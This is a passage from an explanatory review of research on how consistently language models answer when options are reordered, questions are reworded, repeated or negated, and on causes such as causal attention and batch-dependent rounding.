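Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer instead of sampling one, so they could attribute any change to the order. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

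Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the model's answer to a question with one right answer can't flip unless the model is wrong in at least one order. If accuracy over all the rotations is 95% and there are four options, the answers to at most 20% of questions can flip. But this limit has no effect when accuracy on four-option questions is 75% or lower, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

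Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so accuracy alone doesn't explain it. This fits what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected. A slight bias toward option A can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. Ok and colleagues did not test whether uncertainty causes the flips.

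Positional skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). It followed the model's preference for particular letters, which the researchers had estimated on separate questions. A more accurate model will therefore usually flip its answers less often, but the remaining flips may be just as skewed.

The order of options also affected comparisons between models. On benchmarks with at least three options, when every correct answer was moved to the same letter, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 percentage points between the best letter and the worst. About 15% of pairs of models swapped places in the ranking under some rotation of the options. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, and most were released in 2024 or earlier.

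### Letters, positions and examples

In most of these tests A is always the first option, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. To separate the two, Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, changed the labels on questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed models the options without the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option because of its position, choosing it about equally rarely with Latin letters (9.2% of the time), Cyrillic letters (9.8%) and digits (9.0%). Its preference for the last option did depend on the labels, ranging from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. Zheng and colleagues had attributed most of the bias to the letters, so the relative influence of labels and position probably varies between models.

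Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used nonsense questions, where no option is better than another, and found that models relied on position, labels, the worked examples in the prompt, or some mixture of these. The examples can have a large effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took a benchmark of about 14,000 questions and put every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 15.3 points depending on the letter, and by 56.9 points after the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt. They suggest that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, so that a model picks up the imbalance. If so, part of a model's apparent bias comes from the prompt.

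### Why order matters inside the network

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's list using the lists of other tokens. Most chatbots use causal attention, which updates each token's list using only that list and those of earlier tokens. This suits a model that predicts the next token, because later tokens don't exist yet when it generates text. The model also receives information about each token's position, which helps it distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

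If a question lists Canberra before Sydney, the network can take Canberra into account when it represents Sydney, but not the reverse. Swapping the options reverses this and so changes the calculation that leads to the answer. Training may teach a network to give the same answer in both orders, but the design doesn't guarantee this unless developers build the network to ignore the order of the options.

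In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models reading-comprehension prompts consisting of a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the options. The lower score was about the same as their score without the passage.

Causal attention may explain this. When the passage comes after the options, the network represents the options without it and cannot revise them later. The final token of the prompt can attend to the whole prompt, but it has to match the passage to the options in a single step.

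Ok and Lee first tested two other explanations. If the gap arose because the models were used to seeing the passage first, it should have been larger in models fine-tuned on instructions than in models that had only been pretrained, but the gaps were nearly identical. Giving the models five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The models also hadn't forgotten the options, since they could repeat them word for word about as well or better when the passage came last.

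Ok and Lee then compared different kinds of network. In older models such as BERT, where tokens can draw on text both before and after them, the gap between putting the passage first and putting it last was almost exactly zero. These models also differ from chatbots in other ways, so changing one thing inside a single model gives stronger evidence. Ok and Lee took the representations of the options from a run with the passage first and inserted them into a run with the passage last, which recovered 6 of the lost points. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.

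They also did the reverse, keeping the passage first but blocking attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy dropped to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for prompts with the passage last. Blocking attention probably disrupts the network in other ways too, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

Causal attention alone doesn't explain why moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D, since none of the options could draw on the passage. Ok and Lee point out that D is closer to the passage, which suggests that distance also matters. Asking models to write out their reasoning after the full prompt halved the gap in the 21 open models, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters, and cut it by 83% in Gemini, a larger closed model.

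Causal attention affects the premises of an argument in the same way. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" support the same conclusion in either order, but the network represents the first premise without using the second. These experiments on passages don't measure how much this changes a model's conclusions.

### Documents and long lists

Chatbots that search the web or a company's files often receive many documents at once. Earlier researchers had found that models were worse at using a document in the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Li and colleagues tested this by placing the one document that contained the answer at five different positions in a set of 20.

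In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The difference was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. With only 500 questions in each language, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. The effect seems to have mostly disappeared in large models, at least with 20 documents.

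Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 candidate answers to tasks such as medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and the models increasingly chose candidates near the beginning. When the researchers moved the correct answer further down without changing the others, the models chose it less often. The preference for early candidates remained when the numbering ran backwards, so it wasn't a preference for low numbers.

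Lengthening the prompt alone did not produce the same decline. When the researchers added about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text, Llama-3.1-8B did no worse on one task, though it lost 8.5 points on the diagnosis task. As the number of candidates grew, the score the model gave to the correct answer fell sharply, while the scores of the competing answers stayed roughly level.

Lin and colleagues also examined how the networks distributed their attention across the list. With 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B spread it fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates, but both still favoured early candidates in their answers. So causal attention may make a network sensitive to order, but we can't tell from a map of its attention which position it will favour. Most of the models in the study were small and open, although accuracy also declined for the one strong closed model.

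### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. If the model picks whichever answer comes first, its verdict doesn't measure quality. Swapping the answers and asking again will reveal this.

In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) published on X, models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model reversed its verdict on 45% of the pairs the benchmark counts as decisive, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. The versions were very similar, so some reversals are to be expected. A judge that tossed a coin each time would reverse itself on half the pairs, so the median figure could largely reflect indecision. A rate well above half, like GPT-5.4's, requires a tendency to favor whichever version appears in a particular position.

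The rate can be much lower when the judge is decisive. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text, on pairs of statements from political science research. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. When the researchers repeated 493 requests exactly, the winner changed in only 1.4% of them, so most of the flips came from the order. Jev leaned toward the second statement in one study but had almost no overall lean in the other, so a correction that worked for one study would not have suited the other.

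Judges that give marks instead of comparing answers have the same problem. They usually receive a list describing what each mark means, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the marks in a five-point list. The judges favoured particular places in the list, which varied from judge to judge. Averaging over balanced orders cancelled the bias, but it improved agreement with human markers only for strongly biased judges.

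*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos. Only the weakest model, Phi-3.5-Vision, clearly favoured early options. In one test of 500 questions, it chose A 8 percentage points more often than A was correct, while every capable model stayed within 1.4 points. The bias appeared when Phi-3.5-Vision replied with a bare letter and was not significant when it answered in the requested form. But models at every level, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the last option less often than they should have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the opposite way on the Ukrainian examination, so strong models don't share a single favourite position.

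### Frontier models

On familiar benchmarks, the strongest models now seem almost unaffected by order. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the answers of leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and those of small models on 25% to 30%.

These low figures may mean that order doesn't affect the models, or that the questions are so easy that a slight preference for one position never changes an answer. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on every possible order of the options in questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge. Statistical tests could detect a position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score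 above that range on MMLU, and Tamba concludes that the absence of a visible bias there should be read as "not measurable, not unbiased". None of the four models was at the frontier in 2026, so the result is a warning about the test and doesn't show that the strongest models are biased.

Random variation can make a model look more sensitive to order than it is. Ok and colleagues gave three closed OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations and asked the first order twice:

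| Model | Answer changed, same order twice | Answer changed, two different orders | Flip rate over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

GPT-6-luna had a high flip rate when the order changed, but most of this instability also appeared when the question was repeated unchanged. For the other two models, reordering made no clear difference.

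In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on harder material, which reduces the problem Tamba described. They used 1,700 questions from graduate-level and legal examinations, on which the models scored between about 56% and 72%. Each model answered every question in eight different orders, and eight times in the original order. The models included GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all set to reason only briefly. These models are from 2026 but are not the most capable from each company.

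For the language models, reordering added only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points to the share of questions with changed answers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, changed its answer on 46.3% of questions when they were repeated unchanged and on 51.1% when the order changed, so most of its inconsistency was random variation. Jev was more repeatable than any of the language models, but reordering added almost 26 points. Twelve imitations of Jev were even more repeatable, yet between 23% and 64% of their initially correct answers became wrong at some point during the reordering.

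Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer to 170 questions but got only six more right. It went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52.

For the same reason, roughly equal numbers of gained and lost correct answers don't prove that the changes are random. The LSAT study concludes that its small models' changes are random because they gained about as many correct answers as they lost. But Jev gained 120 and lost 113 when the order was reversed, and most of its instability comes from order. Only repeating the original question can separate random changes from those caused by order.

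Ovcharov hid the questions and had models choose among four answer options. A preference for some position can affect a model's choice more when it has less information, so this experiment reveals preferences that a normal test may miss. Ovcharov placed the correct option in each position in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first only 7.7%, so its accuracy rose from 12% when the correct option was first to 65% when it was last. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often and got about half the questions right wherever the correct option was.

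Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both did better than chance without seeing the question. They recognised some correct options from the wording alone, perhaps because the wrong ones didn't sound like real law. If a model ignored what the options said, its accuracy with the correct option in a given position would equal how often it chose that position, so its accuracies for the four positions would add up to 100%, however strongly it preferred some of them. Sonnet's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%. Sonnet also strongly preferred one position, while GPT-5.6 had almost no preference. The experiment doesn't show how often Sonnet's preference changes its answer when it can see the question.

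Questions without a right answer avoid the problem of high scores. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five responses to an international crisis, listed in random order. Across 29,580 answers, Claude chose the first response 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a model unaffected by order. The difference is too large to be chance, though it matters little for any single decision.

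A model's bias toward certain answer letters can depend on the language of the question. Li and colleagues tested models in five languages, keeping the correct answer at the same letter throughout each run. They asked the models to think step by step but did not use their extended reasoning modes. Depending on the letter, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages. Longer reasoning removed most of the bias that remained in an earlier DeepSeek model.

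The best current models are much less sensitive to the order of a short list than the best models of 2023, and on hard English questions, changing the order affects their answers less than random variation does. This may not hold for other languages, for close comparisons between two texts, or for lists with dozens of options. On the legal questions with 32 options, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed its answer across the eight orders on 65% of questions and GLM-5.3-Flash on 98%, though some of these changes will have been random.

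### Open-ended answers

Most people ask a chatbot questions such as what the capital of Australia is, without giving it a lettered list of answers. A preference for the letter A can't affect the model's answer in those cases, so a flip rate from a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary writing.

How stable a model appears also depends on how researchers read its answer. Ok and colleagues took the letter the model rated most probable right after the prompt, rather than letting it write a response. *Bits or permutations?* cites earlier work that compared this method with reading the model's written answer. When the two disagreed, the written answer was more stable when the options were reordered. Tests based on the first letter may therefore exaggerate how unstable a model would seem to a user.

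Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look better than it is. In Ovcharov's study, GPT-5.6 chose the correct option for 51.5% of 8,128 questions without seeing the question text, even though Ovcharov had already removed the questions that another model could guess. A model that reliably picks the right option from a list of four might not produce that answer without the list.

Open-ended answers can vary in ways that multiple-choice letters don't capture. For example, two replies about a medical treatment might recommend the same drug, but only one might mention a dangerous side effect. Someone has to judge which differences matter to decide whether such replies are consistent. If the judge is another language model, its judgment may depend on which reply it reads first.

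## Experiments that reword or repeat the same question

Reordering the options is only one way to change a question without changing its answer. Researchers also repeat a question exactly, reword or reformat it, or add text that has nothing to do with it:

| Design | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "What is the capital of Australia?", several times in separate conversations |
| Rewording or reformatting | "Which city is Australia's capital?", or the same question with options numbered (1) and (2) instead of A and B |
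| Irrelevant text | "My neighbour has a new bicycle. What is the capital of Australia?" |

As with reordering, the repeated question provides the baseline for the other two designs.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can change because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Many models run in a number format called BF16, which near the number 1 can only represent steps of about 0.008. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

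- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A common explanation for the changing order was that the many processors on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. Horace He disputed this in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he argues that generating text usually doesn't involve the steps this explanation requires, and that the main cause is the changing load on the server.

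A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software may divide up the sums differently depending on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be repeatable for any given batch. But users don't control which other requests arrive at the same time, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores each time it is run.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and every later token depended on that choice.

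*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone and then in four different batches. Its output changed only in the batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. Because the demonstration used only one prompt, it doesn't measure how often such changes occur.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on whole benchmarks by running four small models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models that did not write long reasoning. Long reasoning gives rounding more chances to change a token, and an early change can alter the rest of the reasoning. On a larger set of mathematics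 problems, the same reasoning model varied by only about 1 point, so part of the 9 points comes from the small number of questions.

Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation, and Thinking Machines published code meant to give the same result for any batch size. Most users of commercial chatbots can't choose either option. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on greedy decoding to be reproducible when they test models or use them as judges. If researchers ask each version of a question once at temperature zero, rounding may account for some of the changed answers.

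### Repeatable and random errors

To divide a model's error into bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 answers to each question. Their coding experiment shows how the calculation works. Suppose a program must pass two tests, and two models each pass half of them on average:

- Model X always passes the first test and always fails the second. Its error is entirely bias.
- Model Y passes each test on half of its attempts, at random. With a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error on each test is 0.5. The average result is 0.5 away from a pass, so bias² is 0.25, and the other 0.25 is variance. Half of its error is random.

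For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. The pattern also appeared when models wrote code, using prompts whose worked examples stayed the same between runs. In the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples had changed from run to run.

Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning had a clearly higher random share, although both groups were about equally accurate. This means question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes randomness, because a model may write more after its reasoning has gone wrong.

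As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that repeatable error could dominate if developers train a model toward a badly specified goal.

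The mix also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions in several prompt formats. Older models such as Pythia-12B and Bloom-7.1B changed their answers on roughly a fifth of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and on more than half of those in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. Their accuracy was low on both, between 20% and 29%. The models appear to have learned the misconceptions and repeated them, whereas they were closer to guessing on the medical questions.

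### Formatting and the way researchers score answers

In the best-known early result on wording, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where replacing option labels such as "A:" with "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

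Hua and colleagues argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. For multiple-choice questions, scoring programs often compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of checking a written reply. For open questions, they may look for exact words. If the reference answer is "50 years", a program that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks, so a prompt that leads the model to write the number in words lowers the score.

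To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in twelve prompt templates that changed the instructions and layout but not the question. They scored the answers by the usual methods and then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the reference. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge. Its standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

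The improvement did not depend on using recent models. For Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. On a mathematics benchmark whose usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy hardly varied with either method. These results are good evidence that rigid scoring inflated many earlier estimates, and it may account for part of the 76-point figure.

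Average scores don't show that individual answers are stable, since gains and losses can cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but on the other 27% the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

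The objection also applies to Ganesh and colleagues' figures, since they compared the probabilities of the options rather than reading written answers. A user might therefore see fewer changes than they report. The contrast between misconceptions and medical questions is harder to explain this way, because both were scored the same way.

### Rewording whole questions

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and let the models answer in their own words. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question, for example by changing the order of the clauses or making the tone more formal. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original, then used GPT-4.1-mini and a second, smaller model to check whether the rest asked for the same information.

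The experiment covered 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 families, and four benchmarks. For the factual questions, four judge models labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and at least three had to agree. For mathematics, a program treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Rigid scoring is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, which for GPT-4.1 were:

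| Benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Most common result differs from the original | Results differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

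GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell by less than one point, but for almost 30% of the questions, its answers received different labels depending on the wording. Across all the models, average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less and never by more than 7.3. Up to 47% of questions had conflicting results.

Some of these conflicts are between answering and declining to answer. If a model gives a wrong date for one wording and says it doesn't know for another, the two responses get different labels, but the model's accuracy is the same. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 64% on average over the paraphrases. These changes still matter to users, but they are more about the model's willingness to answer than about what it asserts.

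Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding and attributed the variation to the models' sensitivity to wording. Rounding can change answers even with greedy decoding, so the figures probably include some variation that would occur without rewording. The figures also depend on the number of paraphrases, because each additional wording is another chance for a conflict.

The researchers also measured the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one wording. In some cases this was about 30 percentage points higher than the share it answered correctly in the original wording. They conclude that models often fail to retrieve knowledge they have. That seems plausible for obscure facts, which are hard to guess, but less so for questions with only a few likely answers. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more accurate and more consistent.

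### Irrelevant text

Faghih and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems could cause large changes in performance. Irrelevant notes can also change probability forecasts. Length alone is less of a problem. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, thousands of irrelevant tokens lowered a small model's accuracy on one task but not on another.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for the irrelevant instructions that most change a model's behaviour. One model wrote 24 system prompts about topics such as style, rituals or imaginary characters, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers kept the five that worked best, had the model write new versions of them, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on new questions.

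With the irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60% when instructed to reason step by step. PromptWizard, a program that writes prompts for a specific task, reached 68%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did slightly worse with the irrelevant prompts than with the instruction to reason.

Hua and colleagues' objection may apply here too. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 33% on MATH500 when told to reason step by step, and 46% with an irrelevant prompt. In Faghih and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B, an older model of similar size, scored 92% on a sample from what appears to be the same benchmark, so Qwen3.5-27B could probably solve many of the problems it was marked wrong on. The irrelevant prompts also had to tell the model to answer the question directly, which may have helped it finish or present its answer properly without improving its mathematics.

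Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that would make models choose the first option, and the prompts they found worked better than the instruction "Always pick the first answer". Scoring is a less likely explanation for this result. The prompts used themes of being first, so they weren't entirely unrelated to the behaviour. The experiment shows that a deliberate search can find odd text that steers a model, but an unrelated remark from an ordinary user would probably have a much smaller effect.

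### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, combines repetition with small changes to the question. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family began with one prompt, such as this question about a picture: "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The writers made the other three by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout or details of a picture. The correct answer could differ within a family, so each family tests whether a model can use the same skill repeatedly and isn't strictly a test of invariance.

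The prompts are not typical of everyday questions, because the writers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out after the writers had finished the prompts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model succeeded on four tries at each of its four prompts, 16 in all, they averaged 86%. Four of the 18 models illustrate the range:

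| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6 Luna succeeded on some tries and failed on others for 24.5% of prompts, which is the gap between its "at least one of four" and "all four" scores. The gap is only 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, so nearly all of its errors are repeatable. If Astra's failures had been scattered at random over the tries, it would have succeeded on all 16 in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models' errors become less random on easy questions.

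A judge model attributed 73% of the remaining wrong answers to misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. On text-only families, the nine best models passed all 16 tries between 83% and 97% of the time. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered version in the prompt.

Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer each original prompt once, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The people got 80.3% right on the 315 prompts that were still candidates. The researchers then removed a family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its original prompt, or if it had other faults. This selection raised the human score to 90.8% on the 136 original prompts that remained.

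People's 90.8% can be compared with the best models' 96% to 98% on a single try, but not with their 86% over 16 tries, because nobody asked people to answer the variants or repeat a question. Anyone who sometimes makes mistakes would also score much lower if they had to be right 16 times in a row. So the exam shows that leading models still fail some simple tasks, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent on them.

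### What a paraphrase test can prove

Rewording a question can change its meaning without anyone noticing. For example, "When did Canberra become Australia's capital?" and "When did Australia's government move to Canberra?" look equivalent. But a model could reasonably answer 1913 to the first, when the capital was named, and 1927 to the second, when parliament moved there. A researcher who treated the questions as paraphrases would record these answers as inconsistent.

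Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their paraphrases. On GSM8K, the people agreed with the automatic check in 92.4% of cases, which leaves 7.6% of the paraphrases doubtful. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if the doubtful ones were spread at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47). A doubtful paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, but GPT-4.1's results conflicted on only 15% of the GSM8K questions, so faulty paraphrases could account for many of those conflicts.

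The average accuracies support the same conclusion. Almost every model scored 4 to 6 points lower on the reworded GSM8K questions, from weak models that started at 63% to strong ones that started at 94%. If the wording had confused the models, the weak ones would probably have dropped more. A similar drop for all of them would be expected if about one paraphrase in twenty had lost information needed to solve the problem.

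The researchers also repeated the analysis with a stricter check, keeping a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. They then looked again at how often the most common result over all the wordings differed from the original one:

| Model | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
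| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is holds for the weak models but not for the two GPT-4.1 models, where between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency disappeared when the check changed. Flaws in the test may therefore account for a larger share of the apparent failures in better models.

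Rewording a question can also make it harder without changing its meaning. In Humanity's First Exam, different models tended to fail the same prompt in a family. Reviewers had checked that all four prompts in one spatial reasoning family required the same logic, yet 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. That prompt had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together had 11. If each model had its own sensitivities to wording, the failures should have been spread more evenly, so this prompt was probably more difficult.

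Researchers can separate the effect of wording from random variation as they do with reordered options, by comparing pairs of answers:

effect of rewording = P(answers differ, different wordings) − P(answers differ, same wording).

Suppose a model's answers differ in 15% of pairs with different wordings and 12% of pairs with the same wording. Rewording then adds 3 percentage points, and most of the inconsistency would have occurred anyway. If the answers instead never differed when the wording stayed the same, rewording would be responsible for the full 15%. As long as people agree that the wordings mean the same thing, this comparison can prove that a model breaks invariance, but not that it is invariant, because the model may still react to a wording that nobody has tried.

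## Tests of contradiction between logically linked answers and probabilities

A paraphrase test compares answers that should be the same. Researchers can also ask questions whose answers differ but constrain one another:

| Link | First question | Second question | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035? | Will half of them or fewer be women? | The two chances add up to 100% |
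| Reversal | Who is Tom Cruise's mother? | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Each answer is the person named in the other question |
| Checking | What is 7 + 8? | Is it true that 7 + 8 = 15? | "Yes", if the first answer was 15 |
| Implication | Will Argentina win the next World Cup? | Will Argentina survive the group stage? | The second chance is at least as high as the first |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that when the correct answers to several questions must satisfy a known rule, a model that breaks the rule has given at least one wrong answer, even if nobody can tell which. As with paraphrases, passing proves much less than failing, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

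Researchers usually ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't adjust its second answer to match its first. They still need the unchanged question as a baseline.

### Negation

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues negated questions from six benchmarks, for example turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. For six smaller open models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%.

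Few people would ask such a question, so a model might reasonably treat "not" as a typing mistake and answer the question it assumes the user meant. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. It is less plausible for questions like Gu and Chen's "Is it false that cats are not mammals?", and GPT-5.4-mini still got at least one question wrong in about 40% of their groups of five.

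The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason inside Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Adding "not" weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened an alternative the model favours, such as "Paris". The model still answered "Madrid" if the weakening was too slight, and it tended to do so when "Madrid" was itself the favoured alternative.

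Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a somewhat different account of two other small models. They found that the models suppress the negated word to some extent, but mainly build a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" makes liquids and solids more likely. They also found that some attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts, and disabling it greatly improved accuracy on negation. In both studies, "not" changed the network's internal processing but did not always change its answer.

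A model can even contradict itself within one reply. Asher and Bhar asked Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, whether "A young girl rides her bike" implies "This little girl is riding her bike". They told it to answer "entailment" if the second sentence could not be false when the first was true. The model wrote that the second sentence could not be false, but then answered "neutral".

### The reversal curse

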